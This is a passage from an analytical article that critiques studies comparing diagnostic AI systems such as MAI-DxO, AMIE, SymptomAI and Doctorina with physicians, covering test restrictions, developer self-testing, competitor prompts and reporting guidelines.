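| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The most accurate physician diagnosed 41% of cases correctly. The AI systems were scored on all 304 cases and the physicians on only the 56 most recent. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so this difference did not favour them. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) wrote that MAI-DxO's accuracy was "more than four times higher" than the physicians'.

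### Objections to the comparison

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues explain that the cases are online, so a search could have returned the answer, and that some search engines add AI-written summaries. King and Nori say the restriction also allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance". The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* contains the objections that the physicians also had no colleagues or specialists to consult, and that the cases test recognition of rare diseases rather than common ones.

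Blocking web searches was justified because the physicians might have found the answers online, but the researchers could have given them offline textbooks that did not contain the cases. The 19.9% therefore measures how well generalists can identify rare and difficult diseases from memory in about 12 minutes. In practice, many would look things up or refer the patient.

It is unclear how much reference tools would have helped the physicians in SDBench, but they would probably have narrowed the gap without necessarily closing it. Physicians who had their usual references still scored lower than o1-preview on six written cases, though so few cases are weak evidence. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in the journal *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, reports that on complex reasoning tasks AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the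 same systems, though such tasks cover only part of clinical practice.

Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could master all these cases, and ask whether a hospital team would be a better comparison. A team is the more realistic standard for patients this complicated, but SDBench can't score one because it uses the treating team's diagnosis as the correct answer.

Mind Matters' *Is Microsoft's New AI System Better Than Doctors?* (2025) reports a critic's charge that MAI-DxO had merely repeated solutions from its training data. The 56 most recent cases are a good test of this, because most of them appeared after the models' training data ended and Microsoft's developers settled their methods before running any system on them. MAI-DxO did about as well on these cases as on the other 248, so memorisation is unlikely to explain its lead.

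In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object to pitting AI against doctors and argue that developers should aim to make good doctors better. SDBench didn't test physicians working with MAI-DxO, so it can't show whether the system would improve their performance.

SDBench is also an easier test of interviewing than its description suggests. The gatekeeper answers in clinical language, and Nori and colleagues call it an "oracle" about the patient. The opening can also contain a lot of evidence. One describes a man at a hospital in Argentina with fever, respiratory failure, abnormal areas on lung imaging and a high proportion of red cells in the blood. Hx2Dx would have given only his age, sex and complaint. These differences may partly explain why o3 reached 78.6% on SDBench, while the best of the seven models in Hx2Dx gave a fully correct diagnosis in only 36.6% of cases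 from the same journal. But most of those seven were smaller or cheaper models, and they received no result when they requested a test that the original clinicians had not done.

### Later comparisons with physicians

Later studies of more ordinary patients found smaller differences. When OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians read the same emergency department notes, the model's accuracy at triage was about 12 percentage points higher than the better physician's. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the blogger allenlimd objects that five of the o1 paper's six experiments used physicians' results from earlier publications, so changes over time or between graders could explain part of the model's lead. The emergency comparison doesn't have this weakness, because the physicians and the model worked on the same cases.

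In the Boston clinic, where clinicians worked under nearly normal conditions, reviewers found no significant difference between the clinicians' lists of diagnoses and AMIE's. This result shows that MAI-DxO's fourfold advantage over unaided generalists on difficult published cases is a poor guide to the difference between models and physicians in an ordinary clinic. It doesn't show that MAI-DxO would lose its lead if physicians had more help, because the Boston clinicians had more information than AMIE and the cases were easier than those in SDBench.

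SymptomAI's comparison restricted in another way the physicians, who read the agent's conversations but could not ask the users their own questions, search online or use a language model. Only three family physicians took part. Each wrote diagnoses for two-thirds of the 517 conversations and judged the other two physicians' lists for the remaining third, so the result depends heavily on these three people.

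Breda and colleagues accept that physicians might have obtained different information, but they expect the effect to be small because SymptomAI was also more accurate in the conversations that seemed most complete. This is good evidence that incomplete transcripts don't fully explain SymptomAI's higher accuracy. However, the physicians could judge completeness only from the information SymptomAI had obtained. An interview about stress and screen time can seem sufficient to diagnose a tension headache if the interviewer never asked about pain on chewing. A fairer comparison would randomly assign users to an interview with either SymptomAI or a physician.

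### Developers who test their own products

Microsoft built both SDBench and MAI-DxO, and Google ran the studies of AMIE and SymptomAI. Developers have the expertise and access to run such tests, but they also choose the cases, the scoring and what the system is compared against. Microsoft used cases hidden from its developers, which guards against designing a system to suit the test. But outside researchers could not yet use SDBench to check the results when Microsoft announced them.

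*Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer example of how the choice of competitor can affect the result. It tested Doctorina, a medical chatbot made by the authors' employer, on invented cases written by physicians. Doctorina followed a detailed process for taking a history, considering alternatives and planning treatment. Its competitor was GPT-5 with a single instruction: "Imagine that you are a doctor. Make a diagnosis or diagnoses."

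| | GPT-5 | Doctorina |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis (%) | 86.6 | 91.3 |
| Reference alternatives listed (%) | 23.6 | 46.7 |
| Average exchanges with the patient | 0.66 | 11.85 |

The instruction did not tell GPT-5 to ask questions or list alternatives, so its low score for alternatives is little indication of its ability. Kozlova and colleagues state that they deliberately chose a minimal competitor and that the results don't show Doctorina to be better than GPT-5 with equivalent instructions. GPT-5 diagnosed 87% of patients while asking almost no questions, so the opening messages must contain most of the evidence it needed. A high diagnostic score on these cases is therefore weak evidence that a system can interview patients.

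The 4.7-point difference, 232 correct diagnoses for Doctorina against 220 for GPT-5 in 254 cases, is also uncertain. The researchers did not keep the paired results for each case, so they could not calculate its statistical significance. If Doctorina had correctly diagnosed 12 cases that GPT-5 missed and missed none that GPT-5 got right, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. If those numbers had been 30 and 18, the difference would not be significant.

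The comparison also leaves out seven of the original 261 cases, six that Doctorina did not finish and one that GPT-5 did not finish. Kozlova and colleagues explain that Doctorina may withhold a diagnosis when it needs more information, which can be the right decision, though a patient would still leave without an answer. If every unfinished case counted as a failure, Doctorina's lead would be between 2.3 and 5.0 points, depending on how the other system did in each case.

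Physicians associated with the project reviewed the cases and scoring rules, and they knew which project they were reviewing. Nobody checked the automatic evaluator against independent physicians. Outside clinicians could review the cases and scoring rules, check the evaluator, and choose GPT-5's instructions.

### What reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose. TRIPOD-LLM applies to biomedical studies of language models, CHART to studies of chatbots that give health advice, and STARD-AI to studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI systems. According to Kozlova and colleagues, TRIPOD-LLM emphasises transparent study design and data handling, human oversight, reference standards and separate results for each task. Under CHART, researchers should report details of the chatbot, the prompts and how they judged its answers.

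STARD-AI extends an older checklist for medical tests. Researchers who follow it report how they selected the patients, how they established the reference diagnosis, and whether the people who established it knew the system's result. These details would help readers detect incorporation and verification bias.

None of the three guidelines appears to have a separate item on who gathered the evidence. Researchers who describe their data as "emergency department notes" may meet a requirement to name the source without saying that hospital staff had already questioned the patients. Disclosure also does not make a comparison fair. Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM in reporting AMIE's interviews with patients, and Kozlova and colleagues drew on the same guideline in reporting a comparison with a model that asked hardly any questions.

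Another item could require researchers to state who chose the questions and tests for the model and for any physicians in the comparison. For SymptomAI, they would report that the agent chose the questions for both.
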